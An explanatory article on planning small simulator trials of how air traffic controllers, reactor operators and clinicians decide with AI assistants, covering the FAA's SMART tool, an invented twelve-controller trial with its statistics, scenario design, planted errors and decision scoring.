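# Testing how well people decide with AI assistants in safety-relevant work when only a few operators can take part

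## What these trials compare and why they are small

Air traffic controllers, pilots, reactor crews and clinicians make decisions that can hurt people if they go wrong, often with little time. Some now work with AI assistants, software that raises alerts, supplies information or recommends actions during the work but leaves the decision to the operator, who is responsible for it. To test whether an assistant improves decisions, researchers put operators through prepared situations with and without it and grade their decisions. These trials are usually small because few people hold the required licences and their employers can rarely spare them.

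A recent rollout in the United States shows what such a trial would have to settle. On 21 September 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the country's air traffic control, began using SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), a tool for predicting congestion and suggesting changes to routes and schedules, around three airports near Washington, D.C. SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that FAA specialists in Washington analyse the output and send recommendations to a command centre in Virginia, which forwards them to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to act on them. According to Shepardson, in *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*, the plan was to start by rescheduling flights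 cancelled because of bad weather.

Controllers, not SMART, still keep aircraft apart. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* describes the tool's purpose as reducing delays and cancellations, not improving safety. The timescale also matters for testing. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) distinguish planning done months, days or hours before a flight from the tactical control of flights under way, and point out that planning days ahead leaves people ample time to review an automated recommendation. A controller with two aircraft converging does not have that much time.

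On 10 November the FAA extended SMART to all 22 centres that handle traffic between airports. It reported that 180 flights had changed route with the tool's help, and that on average each took 10 minutes less and burned almost 80 gallons less fuel. Ryan's account of those figures doesn't include what the same traffic managers would have achieved with their existing software, or how often they rejected a suggestion. Lawmakers had already complained, in a letter that Rep. Ocasio-Cortez's office (2026) published in October, that they had seen no safety evaluation or testing reports. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, told a House subcommittee on 1 December that the agency was still validating the tool with airlines. According to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*, he named no benchmarks when a member pressed him for those that would show the tool was ready to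 expand.

### Why the assistant's accuracy does not settle the matter

In KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, Phillip Buckendorf, head of the company that builds SMART, offered this reassurance: "The machine never makes a decision." This also means that a test of the software's predictions leaves out what a person does with them, and the outcome depends on that.

Operators may ignore good advice. In the experiment reported in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), assistance raised workers' accuracy by 21 percentage points, but they gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it warranted under the rules of probability, and so missed much of the possible gain. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) isolates a social reason for this. The AI in that experiment was right 85 per cent of the time, more often than any worker alone, and every worker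 improved with its help. But in the group whose reliance on the AI was visible to other people, about a quarter of those who would otherwise have beaten its 85 per cent did not. The other group used the same software. This matters for simulator trials because operators in a simulator generally know that somebody is watching.

Operators may also follow bad advice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a purported AI. Their accuracy fell from roughly 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent when the suggestions were wrong. More experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell.

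An assistant can also hinder more than it helps. Reading a recommendation takes time and attention, and a correct instruction that reaches the pilot late may be less useful than a rougher one that arrives on time. Sometimes conditions in the workplace make the software unusable. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched human specialists under controlled conditions but was unusable in clinics in Thailand, for reasons that researchers discovered only when they went there.

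### The possible comparisons

A trial can measure the operator alone, the assistant alone, the operator with the assistant, and the operator with the workplace's current tool. Comparing any two of these is useful for a different question.

Comparing operators who use the assistant with operators working alone shows whether the assistant changes decisions. Researchers make this comparison most readily, but it can overstate the assistant's benefit. Air traffic controllers already have conflict alerts and clinicians already have monitors, so existing equipment may already provide part of any gain over unaided judgement. A manager deciding whether to replace that equipment needs a comparison with operators who use the current tool.

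Trials can also measure how the assistant performs alone. This shows what would happen if somebody carried out every recommendation unread, and so whether the operator adds anything to the advice. Few safety regulators would permit that arrangement, but the figure helps separate poor advice from poor use of good advice. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) repeats an example from a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone in which people alone were right 55 per cent of the time on one judgement task, people with the AI 69 per cent, and the AI alone 73 per cent. People did 14 percentage points better with the assistant than without it, but 4 points worse than the assistant alone.

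Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* gives their averages in Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two means in standard deviations. Combinations of human and AI did better than the human alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. The second result depended heavily on which was stronger alone. The combination did worse than the AI by 0.54 when the AI was stronger, but better than the human by 0.46 when the human was stronger.

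*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates automatically, also found that the relative strength of the person and the AI best predicted whether AI helped. But its combinations beat people alone by a wide margin only where the AI was stronger. The two syntheses are consistent for operators with a stronger assistant, who improve with its help but still do worse than the assistant would alone. They suggest different results for a strong operator with a weaker assistant, which may well be a veteran controller's position, so a planner cannot simply take the answer from the literature.

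The planner also can't predict how an operator will perform with the assistant from how each performs alone. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, simulated a vehicle crossing a minefield under various divisions of labour between human and AI. Some combinations performed outside the range between human-only and AI-only performance, and changing only the human's role shifted the results significantly. No real people took part, so the size of those shifts is weak evidence about any control room. The warning against interpolating between baselines still applies, so planners have to measure the operator and assistant working together.

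A further comparison suits workplaces that can spare a second person. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) tested a procedure in which a person and an AI judge a case independently and a second person decides if they disagree. People gained more from this than from seeing the AI's advice when the tiebreaker had medium or high ability, but less when the tiebreaker had low ability. The procedure is a serious alternative to an on-screen assistant for decisions that can wait minutes or hours.

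### Three aims that need different trials

People who ask for "a test" of an assistant may want any of three things.

Researchers may want to find problems, so they watch a few operators at work and note where they stumble, such as when they misread a label or receive an alert in the middle of a handover. These trials need no comparison condition, and the developers can change the display between sessions. Small numbers do little harm here, because a fault that trips up one controller in four has about a 97 per cent chance of appearing at least once among twelve. Much of what the FAA has described looks like this kind of work. Bedford said that the agency expanded SMART because aviation companies and others wanted to try it on routes outside the capital region.

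The people running a trial may want to estimate an effect, such as how many more correct decisions operators make with the assistant or how many minutes they save. This requires a fair comparison and an assistant that stays the same throughout the trial. If a developer repairs the display after the fifth session, the repair is useful but spoils the estimate, because the early and late sessions no longer test the same product. The FAA's figure of 10 minutes per flight is an estimate of this kind, but it lacks the comparison needed to interpret it.

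A trial may instead aim to show that safety has not fallen, which is the most demanding of the three aims. Failing to find a significant difference does not show that there is none, and with only four operators that result is almost certain. Researchers have to state in advance how large a loss would be tolerable, then collect enough data to rule out a larger one. Serious accidents are also far too rare to appear in a simulator, so researchers have to grade operators' decisions instead. The lawmakers' questions about SMART concern this third aim. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA's AI-Based Air Traffic Tools* reports that they asked Congress's audit office to determine whether the FAA had set measurable standards for safety, effectiveness and reliability. No number of favorable airline reports about the new routes can answer that.

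### Why few operators take part

The most obvious reason these trials are small is that few controllers are available to take part. According to KRCU's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, the FAA is thousands of certified controllers short of full staffing, and many controllers work mandatory overtime. Leyli-abadi and colleagues write that airspace capacity depends on the workload controllers can sustain. When a controller spends an hour in a simulator, somebody else must therefore handle that hour's traffic.

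Shift rosters further limit how many operators can take part. Operators work rotating shifts, and a supervisor who releases two people on the same afternoon has to find two replacements with the right certification. Few simulators are realistic enough for such a trial, and trainers want the same hours on them for new staff. The employer pays for both the participant and the substitute, and the researchers pay experts to write the situations and grade the answers. Volunteers will probably also be hard to recruit because of how SMART was introduced. The controllers' union said in September that it had not been involved in designing or testing SMART, and the October letter from Congress cited reports that some frontline staff had heard of the rollout only days before it began, or not at all.

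Students or online participants are cheaper to recruit than operators, but they are poor substitutes. *AutoAnalysis* found that crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks over the internet, tended to benefit less from AI than other participants, so a trial that used them in place of operators could misjudge the size of the effect.

### An invented trial

In an invented example, twelve air traffic controllers each work two sessions in a simulator, each in one continuous sitting, one with an assistant and one without. The assistant recommends how to resolve conflicts, which are pairs of aircraft on course to come too close. Each session contains eight prepared traffic situations, called scenarios. Each scenario contains one scored decision, which graders mark correct or incorrect by a rule they fixed beforehand. The experimenters arrange for the assistant's advice to be right in six of the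 eight scenarios and wrong in two. Nobody sees the advice in the sessions without the assistant, but the scenarios are still divided six to two by whether it would have been right.

| Correct decisions (invented trial) | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 51 of 72 (71%) | 65 of 72 (90%) |
| Advice wrong | 16 of 24 (67%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |
| All scenarios | 67 of 96 (70%) | 75 of 96 (78%) |

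Overall, the controllers gained about 8 percentage points. This figure averages a 19-point gain where the advice was right and a 25-point loss where it was wrong, so it depends on the share of cases in which the experimenters chose to give correct advice. That choice also set the assistant's own score at 72 of 96, or 75 per cent, which the controllers narrowly beat when they worked with it.

The size of this invented trial could be correctly reported as 12 controllers, 24 sessions or 192 scored decisions. Reports tend to lead with the largest number, but the three are not interchangeable. One controller's 16 decisions all reflect the same training, habits and opinion of the assistant, and the eight decisions in a session can all be affected by the same poor night's sleep. If one controller had made all 192 decisions, the results would show a good deal about that controller but almost nothing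 about others.

Real operators differ in this way. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) had people mark brief awakenings in sleep recordings with and without an AI. It scored them by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when people find more of the real events and mark fewer false ones. With the AI, the average was 0.56, but one person stayed near 0.43, close to the level of unaided work. A trial that happened to recruit mainly people like that one would have found little or no benefit from the AI.

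If each session and its briefing take half a shift, the 24 sessions in this invented trial take twelve full shifts off the roster, not counting time to practise with the assistant.

### The statistical ideas

The planners of a trial first have to define the target effect (statisticians say "estimand"), which is the exact difference they want to estimate. The definition states which conditions are compared, for whom, and after how much exposure. For the invented trial, the target effect might be the difference in the share of correct decisions with and without the assistant, among certified controllers at one centre, after a stated amount of practice. The effect in the first week and the effect after half a year are separate targets, because people's response to a tool can change as they use it. In OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026), a manager at Alaska Airlines recalled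 that its dispatchers distrusted a tool from the makers of SMART before they came to accept it.

Random assignment means that chance decides who works with the assistant, or in which session they use it. Without random assignment, the keenest controllers might end up with the assistant, or everyone might use it in the second session, when they know the simulator better. The invented trial uses a crossover design, in which each controller works both with and without the assistant, in random order.

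Another twelve controllers would have produced a somewhat different result. The standard error measures how far an estimate typically moves from one such repetition to the next. If all the decisions in the invented trial were independent of one another, the standard error of the 8-point gain would be

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 96 + 0.78 × 0.22 / 96) ≈ 0.063,

or about 6 points. They are not independent, for the reasons just given, so this is only a rough figure. A proper analysis works from each controller's own difference between the two sessions, and its standard error may turn out larger or smaller.

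A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that, over many repetitions, captures the true effect 95 times in 100. It extends roughly two standard errors either side of the estimate, which here gives a range from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 21. The invented data are therefore compatible both with an assistant that does slight harm and with one that improves decisions substantially.

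Whether such a width is acceptable depends on the smallest effect that matters, which is the smallest gain or loss that would change the decision the trial is meant to inform. No formula gives this size, so the people who run the centre have to judge it from the work itself. Power is the probability that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Planners often aim for 80 per cent power and work out beforehand how many operators and decisions they need to reach it.

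Non-inferiority, the formal version of "safety has not fallen", is the claim that the assistant worsens performance by no more than a fixed margin. A trial supports this claim if the confidence interval rules out a larger drop. On the rough interval above, the invented assistant would pass with a margin of 5 points and fail with a margin of 3, so the margin has to be written down before anyone sees the data. The choice of score matters as much, because the assistant would pass at 5 points on all scenarios together even though correct decisions fell from 16 to 10 in the 24 cases where its advice was wrong.

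## Choosing the operators, the scenarios and the assistant's errors

The invented assistant's gain of 8 points would have been different if its planners had recruited different controllers, prepared easier traffic or made the assistant give wrong advice less often. A trial with twelve operators and sixteen scenarios is too small to vary all of these and average over them, as a large trial can, so its planners have to make each choice deliberately and write down the reason.

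### Licensed operators or trained novices

O'Hara and Wachtel's *Validating Cognitive Support for Operators of Complex Human-Machine Systems*, an older paper on testing nuclear control rooms, argues that the people who will use a system should be the ones who test it. It warns against using engineers and instructors as stand-ins, and against using real operators who belong to the design organisation, took part in earlier evaluations, or were picked because they are good. A group made up only of volunteers or senior staff has a similar fault, because it may vary less than the workforce does.

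The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could not get enough trained operators for its laboratory experiments, so it partnered with the University of Central Florida and used students. The researchers simplify the control panel and the procedure until students do the same kind and roughly the same amount of mental work as an operator would on the full version. They call this principle "equal but different".

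Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2022), in *Novices as Models of Expert Operators*, reanalysed three of the programme's studies to see whether novices can stand in for experts. In two of them, 71 students and 18 expert operators worked through the same twelve steps on the same type of touchscreen simulator. They checked that an instrument was in the right state in four steps, watched a reading for a change in another four, and found a control and moved it in the remaining four. In the third study, 30 experts used an analogue simulator to follow a 69-step emergency procedure for a total loss of alternating-current power. All participants rated their own workload on standard questionnaires, and the researchers recorded their heart rhythm, brain activity and blood flow.

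Students and experts on the touchscreen did not differ significantly in overall workload or in the physiological measures, though the experts reported less demand on three scales of one questionnaire. The two groups of experts differed more from each other. On the analogue simulator, 12 of 30 rated their overall workload as high, compared with 1 of 18 on the touchscreen. The procedures also differed, so this gap can't be attributed to the simulator alone.

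With only 18 experts, finding no significant difference is weak evidence that the two groups are equal. A comparison of 71 people with 18 would detect a true difference of half a standard deviation only about half the time.

The abstract of *Novices as models of expert operators* concludes that students can stand in for operators to help identify safety concerns related to workload, but the evidence supports nothing broader. If students take too long to find a control, or an alert pulls them away from another task, licensed operators may well have the same trouble. In a further reanalysis by the NRC, both students and operators had to attempt some actions repeatedly, and both groups underestimated their workload compared with the bodily measures.

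Findings about decision quality don't carry over in this way. Simplifying the task removes much of the knowledge that an operator would use to recognise a bad recommendation, so planners learn little about what the operator would do from a student who follows one. In the mammogram experiment described earlier, wrong suggestions harmed experienced radiologists less than others, which suggests that a study of novices would overestimate how much operators over-rely on the assistant. But novices may also fail to use good advice, so planners can't correct student results by a fixed amount. Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Human Performance Analysis Depending on Operator Expertise*, designed a comparison of students with operators on both a simple and a more complex simulator, which is the kind of design needed to separate the effect of expertise from the effect of simplification.

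In the invented trial, students could try out the instructions and find faults in the display, while certified controllers would make all 192 scored decisions. The planners might sort the centre's controllers into three bands of experience, draw four at random from each, and record everyone who declines. Twelve people can't also represent every shift, sector and attitude to automation, so it's better to spread the sample across one or two characteristics likely to affect the decisions and report the other characteristics.

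### Drawing up the scenarios

Planners who pick scenarios from memory tend to pick dramatic ones. O'Hara and Wachtel recommend sampling from the range of conditions that operators could meet, along three dimensions: the state of the plant, the tasks people have to do, and circumstances known to make those tasks harder, such as fatigue or a second fault hidden by the first. They also want to include multiple failures, even where designers planned only for single ones, because multiple failures happen.

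In air traffic control, the written list might include aircraft converging at the same level, a climb through an occupied level, a pilot who reads back the wrong instruction, and a detour around a storm. It should also include routine traffic in which the right decision is not to intervene. Without such scenarios, controllers soon learn to expect a problem every time, and the trial can't show whether the assistant prompts needless instructions. The planners should also note roughly how often each scenario occurs at the centre. Hazards have to be more common in the trial than in real work for the planners to learn anything about them, so analysts will need these frequencies to estimate what the results imply for an ordinary month.

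*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows how much work selecting scenarios can take. The researchers tested a display for clinicians treating badly injured children, and wanted cases hard enough for advice to matter. They searched five years of records at one hospital, using statistical models that predicted whether a patient would receive a blood transfusion or brain surgery, and found 28 cases with borderline risk. For the potential transfusion cases, two physicians independently reviewed whether each patient had needed blood, and the researchers dropped four cases on which the physicians disagreed. They used twelve of the remaining 24, six borderline for transfusion and six for brain surgery. In each group of six, three patients had needed the treatment.

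An assistant can't improve on cases that every clinician already gets right, so borderline cases are better for detecting a benefit. But the measured gain then applies only to borderline cases. The average improvement across all of a hospital's injured patients would be smaller, because clinicians presumably need no advice on most of them.

A crossover needs two sets of scenarios, because a conflict that a controller has already resolved won't be new to them in the second session. The simplest way to match the sets is to write scenarios in pairs. Both scenarios in a pair have the same hazard, the same number of aircraft, the same time before the aircraft come too close and the same number of acceptable solutions, but different callsigns, directions and positions in the session. *AIRHILT* (Garib, Kambhampaty and colleagues, 2025) describes an open aviation simulator with six families of conflict,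 which uses a stored number to generate repeatable variants with small shifts in the timing of a clearance or the spacing between aircraft. These small shifts preserve difficulty well, but a controller may recognise the second version, so planners also need to make larger changes to surface details such as callsigns and directions.

The scenarios with wrong advice also need to match the others in difficulty. If the planners put the assistant's errors into the hardest traffic, performance could drop there because of the traffic rather than the wrong advice. In the invented trial, unassisted controllers did almost as well in the scenarios chosen for wrong advice as in the others, so difficulty explains little of the gap between the two sets when controllers used the assistant.

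If four controllers who won't take part in the trial work through all sixteen scenarios unaided, they will expose crude mistakes such as an ambiguous briefing, a scenario that everyone solves and perhaps one that nobody can. Their results can't establish that the two sets are equally hard, because with 32 decisions on each set and about 70 per cent correct, the standard error of the difference is roughly 11 percentage points even if all the decisions are independent. The planners should therefore have half the controllers in the trial use the assistant with the first set and half with the second, so that any remaining difference in difficulty affects both conditions.

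Mastrianni and colleagues ran four pilots, two with medical students and two with advanced practice providers (clinicians such as nurse practitioners), and fixed problems after each. The pilots also helped them set the time limit at 30 seconds after the end of the case report, which forced some decisions but still gave people time to answer most questions.

After piloting, the scenarios have to stay secret. Controllers on the same roster talk to each other, so the planners should ask participants not to discuss the traffic and should vary the order of the scenarios between participants. They should disguise any real incident that staff at the centre still remember. The assistant's developers must not see the scenarios either, because they could tune the software to them, even unintentionally. If the scenarios come from old recordings, someone has to check that the developers did not train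 the assistant on those recordings.

### Realism against control

O'Hara and Wachtel divide a simulator's realism into how much of the workplace it includes, how closely it resembles the real equipment in appearance, and how faithfully it responds. Faithful responses probably matter most in a trial of conflict advice, because a controller can tolerate an unfamiliar desk more easily than aircraft that turn too fast.

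More realism gives operators more freedom to change how a scenario unfolds. If one controller turns an aircraft in the second minute and another waits, they are handling different traffic by the fifth minute, and their later decisions are no longer comparable. Watkins, Grasso and colleagues describe the same problem in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, where reactor operators can reach a good outcome by many paths. In the NRC programme's full-scale experiment, a formerly licensed operator on the research team played the supervisor and kept every session on a similar course. This made the sessions comparable, but it also meant there was no real supervisor who might have questioned an operator's mistake or talked a colleague into one.

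The NRC says it aims to balance realism with laboratory control, and to do so the researchers gave up some realism in the experiments with students and touchscreens. They grouped the twelve steps by type and varied the order of the groups, although in a real plant a checking step would never follow a step of either other type.

Realistic tests also cost money and take up operators' time. Mastrianni and colleagues used online videos partly because an in-person simulation requires clinicians to be in the hospital at the right time. Garib and colleagues consider full facilities essential for advanced development and certification but impractical for trying out early ideas. A sensible programme might therefore start with cheap simulations, and reserve the expensive simulator and most of the controllers' hours for an assistant that has done well in the cheap ones.

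The invented trial could compromise by starting each scenario from identical traffic, letting it run freely up to the one scored decision, and stopping soon afterwards. All the controllers would then face nearly the same problem. But the researchers would not see whether a controller who accepted bad advice would have noticed and recovered a minute later, and they would still have to check separately whether controllers behave the same way in operation as in short scenarios.

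### A real, recorded or simulated assistant

Planners can connect the real assistant to the simulator, replay output that they recorded from it earlier, or write the advice themselves.

The real system has its true delays and faults, and it responds to whatever the controller does. But it may behave differently from one session to the next, and the planners can't decide when it will be wrong. Recorded output gives every controller the same authentic advice, but it works only until a controller does something the recording doesn't cover, which is another reason to stop soon after the scored decision. Simulated advice gives the planners the most control. It suits questions about a kind of assistant, such as whether recommendations add anything to a summary, but supports few claims about a particular product.

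Simulated advice can easily be better than a real assistant's in ways other than accuracy, such as speed. When Garib and colleagues ran a working assistant on several runway conflicts, its first warning took about 7.7 seconds on average, and recognising the radio speech alone took about 5.9 seconds. Simulated advice that appeared instantly would give controllers more time to respond than the real assistant would.

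### Why planners plant errors, and how many

A good assistant makes too few errors for a small trial to study. If it is wrong in 2 per cent of situations, a trial with sixteen scenarios has about a 28 per cent chance of including any wrong advice. Most such trials would include none, so they would produce a misleadingly good average and no evidence about over-reliance. The planners therefore use planted errors, which are wrong advice given on purpose to see whether operators catch it.

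The share of planted errors then largely determines the average. With the invented trial's gain on right advice and loss on wrong advice, and *e* as the share of scenarios with wrong advice, the average gain in points is

19.4 × (1 − *e*) − 25 × *e*.

| Share of wrong advice (invented trial) | Average gain from the assistant |
|---|---|
| 5% | +17 points |
| 10% | +15 points |
| 25% (as run) | +8 points |
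| 50% | −3 points |

The gain disappears when about 44 per cent of the assistant's advice is wrong. Whoever plans the test could therefore make the assistant look better or worse just by changing how many errors they plant. Reports should give the results for right and wrong advice separately, and weight any overall figure by the error rate expected in service.

Even that calculation assumes that controllers would treat the advice the same way at every error rate, which they probably wouldn't. Someone who has just caught the assistant making mistakes in two cases out of eight will start checking it, and may reject good advice too. After months of real use with hardly an error, the same person may check very little. So a trial with many errors can understate both the benefit of good advice and the harm of each rare mistake.

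Lowering the share of wrong advice to a realistic level takes more operator time. The invented trial collects 24 decisions with wrong advice from twelve assisted sessions. At an error rate of 5 per cent, collecting 24 would take 480 assisted decisions, or 60 sessions. Planners can compromise by giving controllers a long run of mostly correct advice during practice, which needs no scoring, and placing the errors late in the scored session. They can also accept fewer decisions with wrong advice per controller and claim less about over-reliance.

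Planners need to choose the severity of the planted errors just as carefully. Advice to turn one aircraft directly into another is so obviously wrong that it tests only whether the controller is paying attention. A more useful error resolves one conflict but creates another four minutes later, or relies on a climb rate that the aircraft can't reach. The best source of errors is the assistant's own record of faults, sorted by how hard each is to notice and how serious the consequences would be if nobody noticed it. With two errors per session, the planners might choose one with mild consequences and one with serious ones, but twelve controllers are too few to support separate conclusions about many types of error.

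Two experiments with clinicians gave people deliberately varied advice and reached very different results when it was wrong.

### Thirty-five clinicians with seconds to decide

Mastrianni and colleagues recruited 35 clinicians from six US health systems: 20 in surgery, 10 in emergency medicine and 5 in critical care. Twenty-two were still in training. Each watched twelve simulated cases online, with a vital signs monitor and a spoken report that averaged about 91 seconds. A countdown clock ran out 30 seconds after the report ended. The clinicians chose which life-saving treatments each patient needed, and the researchers scored their decisions on blood transfusion and brain surgery.

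Three cases had no AI support. In three others, a display gathered the patient's findings as the report went on and highlighted abnormal ones. In the remaining six, the same display also showed risk predictions and a recommendation on each of the two treatments after the report ended. The researchers varied the order of these conditions between groups. They simulated the assistant so that each clinician received twelve recommendations, nine right and three wrong. They chose this 75 per cent accuracy, which earlier experiments had also used, to produce enough errors to study over-reliance without destroying trust. They put the wrong recommendations on borderline decisions, where a real system could plausibly err.

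One participant had trouble with the videos, so the analysis covers 34 people and 816 decisions. With recommendations, the odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times the odds without support (95 per cent confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). With the summary display alone, they were 1.26 times the odds without support (0.79 to 1.98), so the summary could have done some harm or brought a sizeable benefit. The comparison between the two displays was also inconclusive, so the experiment doesn't establish that the recommendations, rather than the summary, produced the gain. Clinicians took about the same time to decide in all three conditions.

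The researchers found no significant difference in accuracy between decisions with right recommendations and those with wrong ones. This offers limited reassurance, because in 134 of the 408 decisions assigned to recommendations, the clinicians had answered and moved on before the advice appeared.

The 102 decisions assigned a wrong recommendation provide even less evidence. In 31, the clinician had already moved on. In another 55, the clinician had answered before the advice appeared and kept that answer, which was right 29 times and wrong 26 times. In just two, the clinician switched from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing wrong advice, and in six the clinician gave a wrong first answer after seeing it. Wrong advice therefore caused at most eight errors. The experiment shows that late advice does little damage when people have already made up their minds, but not how the same clinicians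 would treat wrong advice that arrived in time to shape their first answer.

The timing also makes the benefit harder to interpret. Clinicians who chose their final answer while the report was still running were right 64 per cent of the time in the recommendation condition and 55 per cent with the summary alone, although the two displays were identical up to that point. Part of the gap could arise because this early group excludes people who later corrected a wrong answer. Chance and differences between cases may also contribute. Planners of other trials should log when advice appears, whether the operator is still deciding, and what the operator had intended to do.

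### Nurses with good, mediocre and misleading predictions

Morey, Rayo and Woods tested wrong advice more directly in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, published in *npj Digital Medicine*. TDAI's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) dates the paper to 18 June 2025. The three describe the work for general readers in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025).

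Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive care cases. Participants saw each patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results, then rated their concern from 0 to 10. They performed best if they gave high ratings to patients who became emergencies and low ratings to the others. They worked under four conditions: with no AI, with a predicted percentage chance of an emergency, with AI notes marking relevant data, and with both. The algorithm did well in some of the cases and was misleading in others.

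Participants did 53 to 67 per cent better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 per cent worse when they were most misleading. These percentages are relative to how well people told emergencies from other patients unaided. For example, suppose nurses working alone rate their concern 4 points higher for emergencies than for other patients. A fall of 100 per cent removes that gap, and a fall of 120 per cent means they rate their concern 0.8 points higher for the other patients than for the emergencies.

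Adding notes to a prediction made no significant difference, even when the underlying data contradicted the prediction. Notes alone had an effect similar to that of predictions, but weaker. Rayo attributes this to the prominence of the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar. AI Frontiers adds that the algorithm struggled with some cases that nurses found easy without it, and that misleading predictions made nurses misjudge those cases. A planner who put the assistant's errors only into scenarios that people find difficult would miss this kind of harm.

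The experiment had 462 participants, compared with the same laboratory's usual 20 to 30, but only 12 were licensed nurses, and the students took part through a course activity. The analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience, and the authors say that years of experience don't reliably predict who recovers from an AI's mistakes. Still, twelve nurses are too few to show that licensed staff would do as badly as the students. The experiment also used only ten patients. Having hundreds of extra participants makes the averages for those patients precise, but it doesn't make up for the small number of patients, and the most extreme results may depend on very few of them.

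Clinicians in the first experiment usually had an answer before the advice appeared, and the wrong recommendations concerned close decisions. In the second, most participants were students, and the predictions could be badly wrong on easy cases. Any of these differences could explain why wrong advice was so much more harmful in the second experiment. A planner testing a conflict assistant should therefore present advice when the real assistant would, and include errors in easy traffic as well as hard.

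### Training before the scored session

An operator who is still learning the controls makes errors unrelated to the assistant's advice. O'Hara and Wachtel recommend training participants much as staff will be trained for the real system, and they name inadequate training as one reason performance drifts during a test.

It is better to train operators to a set standard than for a fixed time, because an hour of practice leaves some people ready and others not. In the invented trial, each controller might practise until they have completed two scenarios in a row without a handling error, and have shown that they can find the assistant's reasons, reject its advice and switch it off. They would practise in the same way on the simulator without the assistant, so that unfamiliarity with the equipment doesn't lower their performance in the unassisted condition. The planners should cap the practice,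 record how much each controller needed, and decide in advance what happens to anyone who doesn't reach the standard.

To pass the training, controllers must show that they can use the tool. Requiring them to agree with the assistant would teach over-reliance, and requiring them to catch errors like those in the scored scenarios would prepare them for the test itself. Practice should still include some wrong advice if staff will see examples of it in their real training. Otherwise, their response to the first planted error will reflect surprise as well as judgement.

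### What to tell operators about accuracy

Mastrianni and colleagues told participants that the system could occasionally make mistakes but, to avoid biasing them, did not say how accurate it was or how the model was developed. Twelve clinicians reported ignoring the recommendations, and several of them mentioned the possibility of errors or the lack of information about training. One surgical resident expected to be more afraid of contradicting the AI in a real emergency, and had "no idea how accurate it is".

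Telling controllers how accurate the assistant is causes a problem when the trial contains extra errors. If the planners quote the product's real accuracy, say 98 per cent, but make the assistant wrong in two of the eight scenarios, alert controllers will conclude that the assistant is broken or the briefing false. If the planners instead announce that a quarter of the advice will be wrong, controllers will hunt for errors in a way that nobody would at work.

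Planners should usually give operators the same briefing that staff will get in service, including which situations the assistant handles badly, and also tell them that the trial may contain more errors than normal work. This warning will make operators somewhat more watchful, so the trial may understate over-reliance. Leaving it out would make the test more natural, but the planners would then need the operators' consent to withhold information and would have to explain the planted errors afterwards. Every operator should hear the same script, because a casual remark from one instructor can change how an operator treats every recommendation.

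Operators also differ in how much they trust automation before a trial starts. In the NRC programme's experiments on automation, Watkins and colleagues found that this general trust, measured beforehand, predicted how people interacted with the automation and rated it. The invented trial's planners could ask controllers about their trust before the trial. At the end, they could ask each controller how often the assistant had been right and compare the answers with the true figure of six in eight.

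## Scoring the quality of decisions

All the results of the invented trial depend on a grader marking each of 192 decisions correct or incorrect. Two competent graders using different rules could watch the same recordings and reach different conclusions about the assistant, so the planners have to define what counts as correct before the simulator sessions begin.

### What a decision problem has to contain

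Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, set out what an experiment needs to judge whether a decision is good or bad. The person deciding must be uncertain about some state of the world, such as whether two aircraft will come too close, but have information about it and some idea of how often each state goes with that information. The experiment also needs a list of available actions and a scoring rule that gives a value to every combination of action and state. The best attainable choice is the action with the highest expected score, given the information.

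Their example is a person deciding whether to book a flight that may be delayed. Booking earns 0.5 if the flight is punctual and loses 1 if it is late. Declining loses 0.5 if the flight is punctual and earns 0.8 if it is late. If *q* is the probability of a delay, the expected scores are

book: 0.5 × (1 − *q*) − 1 × *q* = 0.5 − 1.5*q*

decline: −0.5 × (1 − *q*) + 0.8 × *q* = −0.5 + 1.3*q*

Booking is the better choice when *q* is below 1/2.8, or about 36 per cent. Finding that threshold requires knowing the payoffs. Without them, a participant who hates delays might reasonably decline to book at 20 per cent.

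Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. Of the 39 that drew conclusions about flaws in people's choices, only 10 had given participants enough information, in at least one condition, to work out the best choice. The paper illustrates the problem with a hypothetical flight-booking study whose researchers conclude that explanations make people over-rely on an AI. The participants know the payoffs and see the model's confidence, but the researchers don't tell them how common delays are or exactly what the confidence figure means. Even a perfect reasoner couldn't identify the best choice from this information, so the researchers have no standard for judging whether participants relied on the AI too much.

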